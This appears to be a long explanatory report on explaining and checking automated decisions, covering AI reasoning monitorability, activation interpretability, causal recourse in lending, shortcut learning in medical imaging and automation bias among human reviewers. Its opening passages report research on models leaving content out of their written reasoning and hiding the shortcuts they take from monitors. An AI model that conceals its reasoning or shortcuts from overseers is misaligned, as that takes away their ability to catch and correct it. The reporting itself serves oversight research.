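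AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. The full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving system are weakening, some faster than expected. This affects automated oversight too, because developers typically have one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains.

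In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down. They call their measures imperfect, but conclude that scaling models to make them more intelligent will make it harder to monitor them through their written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the share of a model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The run was not part of any model that Google released. This increase means that an overseer who sees fewer admissions of shortcuts can't infer that the model is taking fewer.

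An official deciding a benefit claim can still use the model's written reasons. If they mention a missed appointment, the official can check the file to see whether the claimant missed one. The official can also change that fact in the input and rerun the model, several times if its answers vary, to see whether the decision changes. Rerunning the model this way applies Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy to text, and it doesn't depend on the model having described itself correctly.

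### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers have also tried to examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, instead of relying on what it writes. They originally aimed for a complete account of how these numbers produce behaviour. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason he gives is that more of the models' thinking now happens without appearing in their written reasoning.

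Lindsey regards translating activations into ordinary language as one of the more promising directions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way of doing it with two copies of the model. One copy receives an activation h and writes a short description of it. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation, producing ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

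‖h − ĥ‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. As Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can mark the description right or wrong directly. The accuracy of the reconstruction serves as a stand-in.

The trained systems score between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect reconstruction. A good score doesn't guarantee a faithful description, because the formula rewards reconstruction and not readability. The two copies could in principle come to use a private code that means something else to a human reader. To discourage this, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries of text and then penalise large departures from that starting point.

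Researchers look for independent evidence that an explanation reflects what the model did. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A description of its activations suggested that it was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and used the difference to alter the model's state. The intervention worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is reasonable evidence that the description captured something that influenced the output, but the failures suggest that it missed part of the mechanism.

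The descriptions sometimes contain false details, even when the general theme is right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for themes and trusting a claim more when it recurs across neighbouring words. Lindsey's team uses tools of this kind in monitors for Anthropic's own systems but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

According to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a July 2026 Anthropic paper found that Claude can report on only a small set of its internal representations, while a much larger volume of processing runs automatically. If so, even a model's fullest account of itself would leave out most of the process, and people may need to read its internals from outside. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since improved a technique for reading the concepts a model represents partway through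 its processing, though they present the result as preliminary.

Someone refused a loan or a benefit can't use any of these tools without help, because the tools require access to the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released code and trained versions for several open models. For a closed model, a regulator or an independent expert would need the developer's cooperation.

### When an imperfect explanation can direct a check

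Defenders of explanation methods can accept nearly all of this. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of checking a model. On this view, an explanation can sometimes be wrong, as long as it helps people find mistakes they can confirm by other means.

An explanation can lead to evidence that people can check directly. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found faulty examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. They could then examine those examples directly, so it no longer mattered how faithful the descriptions were. Similarly, anyone who doubted LIME's result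 for the newsgroup model could have deleted the word "Posting" from the messages and measured the loss of accuracy.

An explanation method that is often wrong can still help people find errors. Suppose 100 refused applicants each have one error among ten records, and an officer has time to check one record per applicant. Picking records at random, the officer will find about 10 of the errors. If an explanation method points to the record with the error 40 per cent of the time, the officer will find 40, four times as many with the same number of checks.

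If the officer closes a file as soon as the suggested record turns out to be correct, the explanation may leave the other 60 applicants worse off than random checks would, because it gives the officer a reason to stop looking. It is therefore safer to use an imperfect explanation to open an inquiry than to end one.

The defence also needs something independent to check against. An officer can check a debt record against a receipt, and a suspected bias against a table of results for different groups. There is often no such evidence for a prediction about what somebody will do, so the officer can only judge whether the explanation sounds right. The defence would fail too if the institution chose explanations that lead away from its mistakes, as Sullivan and Kasirzadeh fear it might. In the calculation above, a method that pointed to the entry that was wrong less than 10 per cent of the time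 would be worse than picking records at random.

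## When does a correlational model need causal knowledge?

Suppose the bank correctly tells the loan applicant that she would have got the loan if the default rate in her postcode had been 2 per cent. She moves to such an area and applies again. Her score is now 40 + 20 − 8 − 2 = 50, and the bank approves her. But she has the same job, income and debts as before, so she may be no more likely to repay than she was at 46 points. The explanation was accurate about the formula but useless as a guide to becoming a safer borrower. To advise her on that, the bank would have to know what causes people to repay, and its model contains only factors that correlate with repayment.

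### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about the world into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives the usual notation for them.

- Association concerns what one fact suggests about another. P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases that have x. A lender might ask how often people in high-default areas default.
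- Intervention concerns what would happen if someone acted. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone set x, whatever normally determines it. The lender might ask how often people would default if they moved to a high-default area.
- A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a case that turned out otherwise. P(yₓ | x′, y′) is the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred. The lender might ask whether a borrower who defaulted would have repaid with smaller debts.

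Standard machine learning models can generally answer only questions about association, according to *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). A small graph shows why causal questions can have different answers. Suppose a factory near the applicant's home is in trouble. One arrow runs from working at the factory to defaulting, because workers may lose their jobs. Another runs from working there to living in a high-default area, because most workers live nearby. A third runs from the area to the bank's score and represents the postcode term in the formula. No arrow runs from the area to defaulting. The bank's data on 1,000 past borrowers might then look like this:

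| Borrowers | High-default area | Low-default area |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 48 of 160 defaulted (30%) | 12 of 40 defaulted (30%) |
| Everyone else | 4 of 80 defaulted (5%) | 36 of 720 defaulted (5%) |
| Total | 52 of 240 defaulted (22%) | 48 of 760 defaulted (6%) |

The totals make the postcode a good predictor. But factory workers defaulted at the same rate wherever they lived, and the same was true of other borrowers. Moving to a different area would therefore change a borrower's score but not the risk of default. The expected default rate would be 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 per cent whether all 1,000 borrowers moved to low-default areas or to high-default ones.

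A researcher turns such a graph into a structural causal model by adding equations. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) defines the model as a set of observed variables, a set of unobserved background factors, and an equation that calculates each observed variable from its direct causes and its background factor. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged, so the change passes on to every variable further down the graph.

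*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that each step up Pearl's levels requires stronger assumptions or more data. Even a perfect experiment may not settle a counterfactual. Suppose a lender gives debt counselling to a random half of its borrowers, and 90 per cent of them repay, compared with 80 per cent of the others. The trial shows that counselling raises repayment by ten percentage points, but not whether a particular borrower who defaulted without counselling would have repaid with it. Of every 100 borrowers without counselling, 20 default. If counselling never causes a default, 10 of those 20 would have repaid with it. All 20 would have repaid if counselling would also have caused 10 of the other 80 to default. The chance that this borrower would have repaid is therefore between 50 and 100 per cent, and a larger trial wouldn't narrow that range.

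### Four questions in one word

When the applicant asks why the bank refused her, she may want to know any of four things.

| What "why" can mean | In the applicant's case | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model give this output? | Her postcode took six points off her score | Running the model on other inputs |
| Why does the outcome tend to occur? | The factory is laying people off | Research into the causes of default |
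| What would happen if someone acted? | Whether moving house, or paying off a debt, would make her safer to lend to | An experiment, or a causal model of borrowers |
| Does this person deserve the result? | Whether a lender may hold the factory's troubles against its workers | Moral and legal argument |

Post-hoc explanations explain only the model's output, but they are still causal claims because they usually rest on small experiments with the model's inputs. These claims are often more reliable than causal claims about people, since researchers can rerun a model on the same case but can't do the same with a borrower. It is a mistake, however, to treat them as claims about what causes outcomes in the world. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* explains that a variable can cause the prediction without causing the outcome. The postcode in the factory example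 is such a variable.

Knowing the causes of default wouldn't settle what the applicant deserves. If the factory is about to dismiss her, she really is a greater risk, through no fault of her own. A commercial lender may be entitled to refuse her for that reason, while a public fund for struggling regions might exist to help people like her.

### Advice that only fools the model

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, where an action reverses the model's decision, from improvement, where it changes the real condition the model is trying to predict. Moving to another postcode may only get the applicant accepted, whereas paying off debts would probably lead to both acceptance and improvement. They argue that recommending actions that lead only to acceptance amounts to telling people to fool the predictor. They propose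 recommending only actions that lead to improvement. They would also use causal knowledge to design a decision system that stays accurate after people follow the recommendations, so that those who improve are also accepted.

If the applicant still has an 85 per cent chance of repaying after her move, the bank has lent to someone below its own threshold of 90 per cent. If hundreds of people do the same, the low-default areas fill up with riskier borrowers and postcode no longer predicts default well. The advice can then go out of date when the bank retrains its model. König and colleagues later showed that this can also happen when advice changes only an effect of a person's risk, such as the answers in a quick examination, and not the risk itself. They proved that, without additional assumptions, only advice aimed at improvement is sure to remain valid. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic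 Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and Jabbari (2026) tested lending models on real and partly simulated credit data. They found that models that took account of causal responses gave people less incentive to manipulate features that don't affect repayment.

### From nearest counterfactuals to interventions

Karimi and colleagues object that the search Wachter and colleagues proposed describes where a person needs to end up and leaves out how to get there. They replace it with a search for the cheapest set of actions A:

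minimise cost(A), subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x),

where h is the model's decision, x the person's present features, and x_A the features the person would have after acting and after all the knock-on effects.

In their example, a lender approves anyone for whom salary plus five times the bank balance reaches 225,000 dollars. An applicant with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000 has only 200,000. A counterfactual explanation could recommend a salary of 100,000 or a balance of 30,000. But suppose people in this world save 30 per cent of their salary, so that

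balance = 0.3 × salary + U,

where U stands for everything else that affects the balance. The calculation has three steps. The applicant's present figures give U = 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. The intervention sets the salary to 85,000. The equation then predicts a balance of 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000, and the total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. A rise of 10,000 dollars is enough, and by the cost measure Karimi and colleagues chose, it takes about half the effort of adding 5,000 to the balance directly.

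They also used a dataset of German borrowers. For one rejected man of 32, the ordinary search recommended waiting six years, while theirs recommended waiting one year and borrowing 800 less. Across 50 rejected people, the ordinary recommendations required on average 39 per cent more effort with one type of model and 65 per cent more with another. These differences depend on how the researchers measured effort and on equations they estimated by fitting straight lines to the data.

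Ignoring causes can also produce advice that doesn't work at all. Karimi and colleagues imagine a farmer whose model recommends planting rice in a higher field to increase the yield. But higher ground is colder, and the cold may cancel the gain.

The method requires the true graph and its equations, and Karimi and colleagues admit that these are rarely known. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) adds that predicting the result for one person also requires knowing that person's unobserved background factors, which is almost never possible. It therefore estimates what would happen to people with the same recorded features, which makes the advice less personal. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) warns that learning a causal model from data usually means assuming there are no hidden common causes. In the factory example, where people work is a hidden common cause if the bank doesn't record it.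 The bank then sees only the totals in the table, and could wrongly conclude that moving cuts the risk of default from 22 per cent to 6.

A language model could draft a causal graph for the bank, since its training text contains many claims about why people fall into debt. The draft would still be a hypothesis that the bank would have to test on its own borrowers, and fluent wording is no evidence that the arrows are correct.

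Karimi and colleagues respond to the objection about unknown causal graphs by arguing that ordinary counterfactual advice makes causal assumptions too. It assumes that features don't affect one another, or that people can hold the rest of their lives constant without effort or expense. The promise that Wachter and colleagues want lenders to make would avoid part of the problem, because the applicant would know what will get her the loan even if nobody knows the causes of default, though she still wouldn't know whether she will be able to repay it.

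### Decisions that need only a forecast

Many decisions don't require causal knowledge. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare two people making decisions about rain. One faces a drought and is considering paying for a rain dance, which is worthwhile only if dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and is considering taking an umbrella, which is worth carrying if rain is likely enough, whatever the cause.

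They express the difference with a derivative. Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀).

The term ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the action on the outcome. It is zero for the umbrella, which leaves only ∂π/∂X₀, whose value depends on whether it will rain. For the rain dance, ∂π/∂X₀ is zero, because the only value of dancing is the rain it might bring.

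Kleinberg and colleagues apply this to hip and knee replacements under Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. Surgery is painful and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year gets little benefit. Their model used 3,305 facts from earlier insurance claims to identify a high-risk tenth of patients, 24 per cent of whom died between one and twelve months after surgery. They estimate that giving these patients' operations to eligible patients at ordinary risk instead would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect 158 million dollars. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived.

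People can use this forecast without knowing why the patients die, but setting up the problem involved some causal judgement. The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. They also checked whether the high-risk patients had more to gain from new joints, and found no sign that they did.

They list lending among the problems that call for prediction, and this seems right when the bank only has to approve or refuse a loan. The bank wants to know whether the applicant will repay, and her postcode helps it guess, just as clouds help someone guess whether it will rain. An applicant who thinks of moving is like the person paying for the dance, because she wants to change the outcome. She can't learn from the correlation whether moving would do that. The bank also needs causal knowledge when it sets the interest rate, because a higher rate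 means higher instalments, which can push a borrower into default.

Forecasts can be very valuable in such cases. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculate that algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education bring large benefits at no net cost to the government. They say this justifies more development and careful evaluation, but not necessarily immediate expansion. Evaluation again raises causal questions, because measuring the value of a prediction requires unbiased estimates of what would have happened under other decisions, as Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues stress in their bail study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*.

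A correlation is therefore enough when the decision doesn't affect the forecast outcome and the correlation will still hold in new cases. The first condition isn't met when the decision is which treatment to choose or how to advise someone to improve. The second can easily fail, as it has in medical imaging.

### When the model recognises the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Reports mentioned signs of pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 per cent of the NIH images. The network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on patients from Indiana, whose images were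 not in its training data.

A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient reached 0.861. The network could easily have learned a similar rule, because a network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9 per cent of images from these two. One clue to the hospital was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. To test whether differences between hospitals mattered, the researchers built training sets that differed only in the share of pneumonia cases at each hospital.

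| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at those hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the disease, the network scored higher at the hospitals it was trained on and lower elsewhere. The original drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana is harder to interpret. That network scored only 0.805 and 0.733 when tested on each training hospital separately, so it may have recognised pneumonia about as well in Indiana, and the 0.931 may have been inflated. The Indiana figures are also uncertain because they are based on only 39 pneumonia cases.

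DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied an even worse case, in which developers had trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any difference between the sources therefore separated positive from negative images perfectly. These detectors lost half their predictive performance on images from new hospitals. Saliency maps highlighted the left-or-right markers on the images, so the researchers tested the markers' effect by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a millionfold. Hardly any of 1,000 random swaps of the same size had as large an effect.

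The causal graph here has the same structure as in the factory example. The hospital influences both the markers on the image and the chance that a patient is ill, and *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) attributes such misleading cues to confounders of this kind. One remedy is to break the link between hospital and diagnosis when collecting data. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution contribute both positive and negative cases, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Careful data collection of this sort may help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in one public COVID-19 dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical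 professionals.

A model can still be biased when all its scans come from a single machine. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* warns that a sensor's output can drift over time, so if researchers scan the patients first and the healthy volunteers later, a model can learn to tell the groups apart by the drift.

Testing at another hospital catches only cues that differ between hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new sites as well as at the old ones, so a detector that relied on a difference in infection rates between men and women could pass an external test. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that identifies collapsed lungs by the tube might be accurate in every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. The correlation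 between the tube and the condition is real, but like the low predicted risk for asthmatics, it comes from the care that the prediction is supposed to guide.

### Testing what a model relies on

Hospital effects remain a problem in current work. In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) measured how often a model gave the higher score to the sicker of two patients from the same scanner. Their neural network did so 75 per cent of the time when its training data included that scanner and 65 per cent when the scanner was left out. Comparing results with and without the scanner in training also exposed a bug in a second model. A quarter of the liver crops were empty, and on two scanners most patients with empty crops had cirrhosis, so the model could learn that an empty crop meant cirrhosis. On the third scanner, no patients with empty crops had cirrhosis.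 The model's AUC for cirrhosis on that scanner was 0.726 when all three scanners were in the training data, and 0.171, far worse than guessing, when the third was left out.

Every version of the liver models contained enough information to identify the scanner. That doesn't prove the models used this information, and the versions that revealed the scanner most clearly were not consistently the ones that failed on a new scanner. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends testing whether a model relies on a suspected cue by changing the cue while keeping the medical content the same. It also cautions against simply forcing a model to ignore the scanner, because the choice of scanner can indicate how ill a patient is.

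In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite test by removing the medical content. They took 219 images with a lesion, such as a polyp, painted over it with matching tissue and asked nine commercial models that handle both text and images whether the lesion was there. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image. The models had answered correctly for 83 to 89 per cent of the original images, but they still reported the lesion in 41 to 62 per cent of the erased ones. On 20 erasures that specialist doctors had accepted, the figure was 43 per cent. So in many cases the lesion hadn't produced the answer, and measuring accuracy on unaltered images could not have shown this.

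The researchers trained a small model on such edited pairs. It reported only 10 per cent of the erased lesions and was still correct on 85 per cent of the originals. But on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy images, each showing the same patient with and without a polyp, it did no better than the model they had started from. Another version, also trained on unedited images, did much better on unedited pairs from a hospital that had supplied none of its training data.

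## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

A doctor could have seen that the lesion was gone from one of the erased images, but only by examining the image before accepting the model's answer. People often skip that step. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the mistakes it causes into errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. A loan officer makes an error of commission by following the software's advice to refuse an applicant whose debt record is plainly out of date, and an error of omission by overlooking a forged payslip because the software didn't flag it.

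### What a reviewer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to override the system, the information to judge its output, the freedom to use the override, and intentions that fit the role. In practice, this means that a reviewer needs:

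- enough time to examine the case as well as the output
- the competence to judge the case and to know where the system tends to fail
- information about the case that doesn't come from the system
- the authority to refuse or change the output
- no penalty for using that authority

Reviewers who lack time can miss errors even when no machine is involved. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases that a Los Angeles court had decided for the company claiming the debt. Most people sued there for debt never respond, so court staff must find any defects in the claim. They have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements, in files that average 55 pages. The audit found that 4 per cent of the claims should have failed outright, 10 per cent should have led to a smaller award, and 32 per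 cent needed correction before the court ruled.

Formal authority to change a machine's decision can also mean little in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the result, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In the Australian benefits scheme that averaged people's yearly income, staff were supposed to check the debt notices, but they had targets that rewarded them for the number they issued.

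*Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review of research for the French data protection authority CNIL, adds that the way an institution assigns blame affects what reviewers do. Agreeing with the algorithm is safer for reviewers if the institution blames the algorithm for errors they accept but blames them for mistaken overrides.

### How often people accept wrong advice

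Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. To build trust, they made the first ten suggestions correct. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
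| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't measure how often reviewers make such mistakes in hospitals, because the researchers invented the advice and made almost a third of the later suggestions wrong. Real systems may err less often, which could make reviewers less alert to errors. The EDPS notes that vigilance declines when a system rarely fails visibly.

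People defer to other people as well as to machines. In an experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues that Barot describes, doctors received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a person, although people had written all of it. Bad advice worsened their diagnoses under either label. Barot suggests that the advice may have influenced the doctors because they saw it before forming their own view. If so, a colleague's opinion could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

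Some people make the opposite mistake and trust algorithms too little. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make errors tended to prefer human forecasts, even when the humans made up to twice as many errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment, 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while extracting greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Their attitudes to AI predicted their success better than their demographics did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

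### Whether explanations expose mistakes

Early experiments gave little support to the idea that a readable model or an explanation helps reviewers reject bad advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Only some of them could see the model's formula. A short visible formula helped people predict the model's estimates, but people who saw the formula were worse at correcting large mistakes, such as the price it gave a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted them from noticing that the apartment was unusual.

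This result limits how much Rudin's readable models can help a reviewer. The doctors who noticed the strange asthma pattern were studying the model and had time to ask why it behaved as it did. An officer with one file and a formula has to notice that the file is unusual.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People working with the system did better than people or the system alone, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

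Professionals can be misled too. In a 2021 experiment by Maia Jacobs and colleagues, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictitious patients. When a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easy-to-follow explanation, the clinicians chose worse treatments than they did without a recommendation.

Language models can write fuller explanations than the systems in these experiments. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave each of 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked unaided. The others saw a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, all from GPT-4, now an old model. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the unaided group and 7.2 points more accurate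 than those who saw only a diagnosis.

The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for cases where the model's advice was wrong don't support this very well.

| What the radiologists saw | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 25 to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 63 to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% |

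The ranges depend on whether the accompanying text was correct. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who read only the diagnosis. Part of the advantage of reading the reasoning probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers counted only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage, although this restriction also removed cases where the advice could have made the most difference.

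The radiologists who saw the ranked list were the most likely to follow the model's first choice when it was wrong. Designers should be wary of this effect because it is the opposite of what the list should have done. Doctors routinely compare several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, so seeing a list should have encouraged doubt.

### When checking is cheaper than deciding

Explanations help most when they make an answer easier to check than to work out. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* by having people find the exit of a maze with an AI system's help. Solving a hard maze takes a long time, but anyone can trace a highlighted route and see whether it crosses a wall. Such explanations reduced overreliance in the hard mazes.

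The researchers treat reliance as a choice that depends on costs and benefits. Let p be the probability that the output is wrong, L the loss the reviewer avoids by catching a mistake, and c the cost of checking. If a check always reveals a mistake, it is worth the reviewer's effort when

p × L > c.

Suppose one output in 20 is wrong, and a mistake discovered later gives a loan officer an hour of extra work. Checking an output then saves the officer an average of 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes. The officer won't spend 20 minutes rebuilding the applicant's finances, but might spend two minutes comparing a debt record with a receipt. If the model improves until only one output in 100 is wrong, even the two-minute check is no longer worthwhile. The applicant's loss enters this calculation only if the bank makes the officer answer for it. An officer who seems lazy for skipping checks may therefore be responding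 sensibly to the bank's incentives.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld similarly conclude from earlier experiments that explanations rarely help unless they let people verify the answer. Worledge and colleagues designed their court software to allow this kind of checking. It uses language models to judge whether a case meets each legal requirement and highlights the passages or tables in the original documents that support each judgement. In a controlled study, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the software. Those who had it were 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 per cent faster. The gains were greatest where they had to search long documents, where they made up to 62 per cent fewer errors.

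Nielsen and colleagues (2024) found a similar contrast with 206 law students reading legal complaints. When AI highlighted the relevant passages, the students worked 30 per cent faster with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone saved no time and brought no improvement.

A highlighted passage can help a reviewer even if it does not accurately show how the model reached its answer. For example, a reviewer checking for a signature or date that the law requires only has to see whether the document contains it. Highlights help less with errors of omission, because they draw attention away from passages the software missed.

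A risk score is much harder to verify. Barot points out that to propose a better number, a reviewer would usually have to repeat the inference that produced it. The loan officer can check every input and still not know whether the applicant will repay. Shapley values describe how the features affected the score but provide no independent evidence about repayment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in medicine, people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to confirm.

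### Making people decide first

Another remedy is to delay the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to reduce the carbohydrates. Some saw the AI system's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it. These obstacles, which the researchers call cognitive forcing, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing explanations alone, but didn't eliminate it. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

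Reviewers who decide before seeing the machine's advice have a view of their own to compare with it. This saves much less labour, though, because they have to judge the case themselves first. Barot adds that people who have already decided may be reluctant to change their minds even when the machine is right. One alternative is to have a person and a machine judge the case separately and send disagreements to someone else, ideally without revealing which judgement came from the machine. This method doesn't catch cases in which both make the same mistake.

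### When a person and a machine do worse than the machine

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to fall short of the better of the two when the task was to make a decision, and also when the AI alone did better than the people alone. When the people did better alone, adding AI tended to help. Explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference.

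Simple arithmetic shows how a conscientious reviewer can make results worse. Suppose a machine gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question with probability a. The reviewer reverses wrong answers with probability c and right ones with probability f. Accuracy after review is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c,

which is higher than a only if

c / f > a / (1 − a).

If a machine is right 90 per cent of the time, a reviewer improves its accuracy only by being more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. An officer who reverses 40 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones is only eight times as likely to do so. In 1,000 files, this officer would correct 40 of the 100 wrong answers but reverse 45 of the 900 right ones, leaving 895 correct instead of 900. With a machine that is right 70 per cent of the time, the same officer would correct 120 wrong answers and reverse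 35 right ones, raising the total from 700 to 785.

The required ratio rises to 99 when the machine is 99 per cent accurate, so as models improve, reviewers need to get better at telling the machine's errors from its correct decisions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 the irony that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly.

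A randomised trial in medicine suggests that people also struggle to use a machine that outperforms them. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, and half of the doctors had access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

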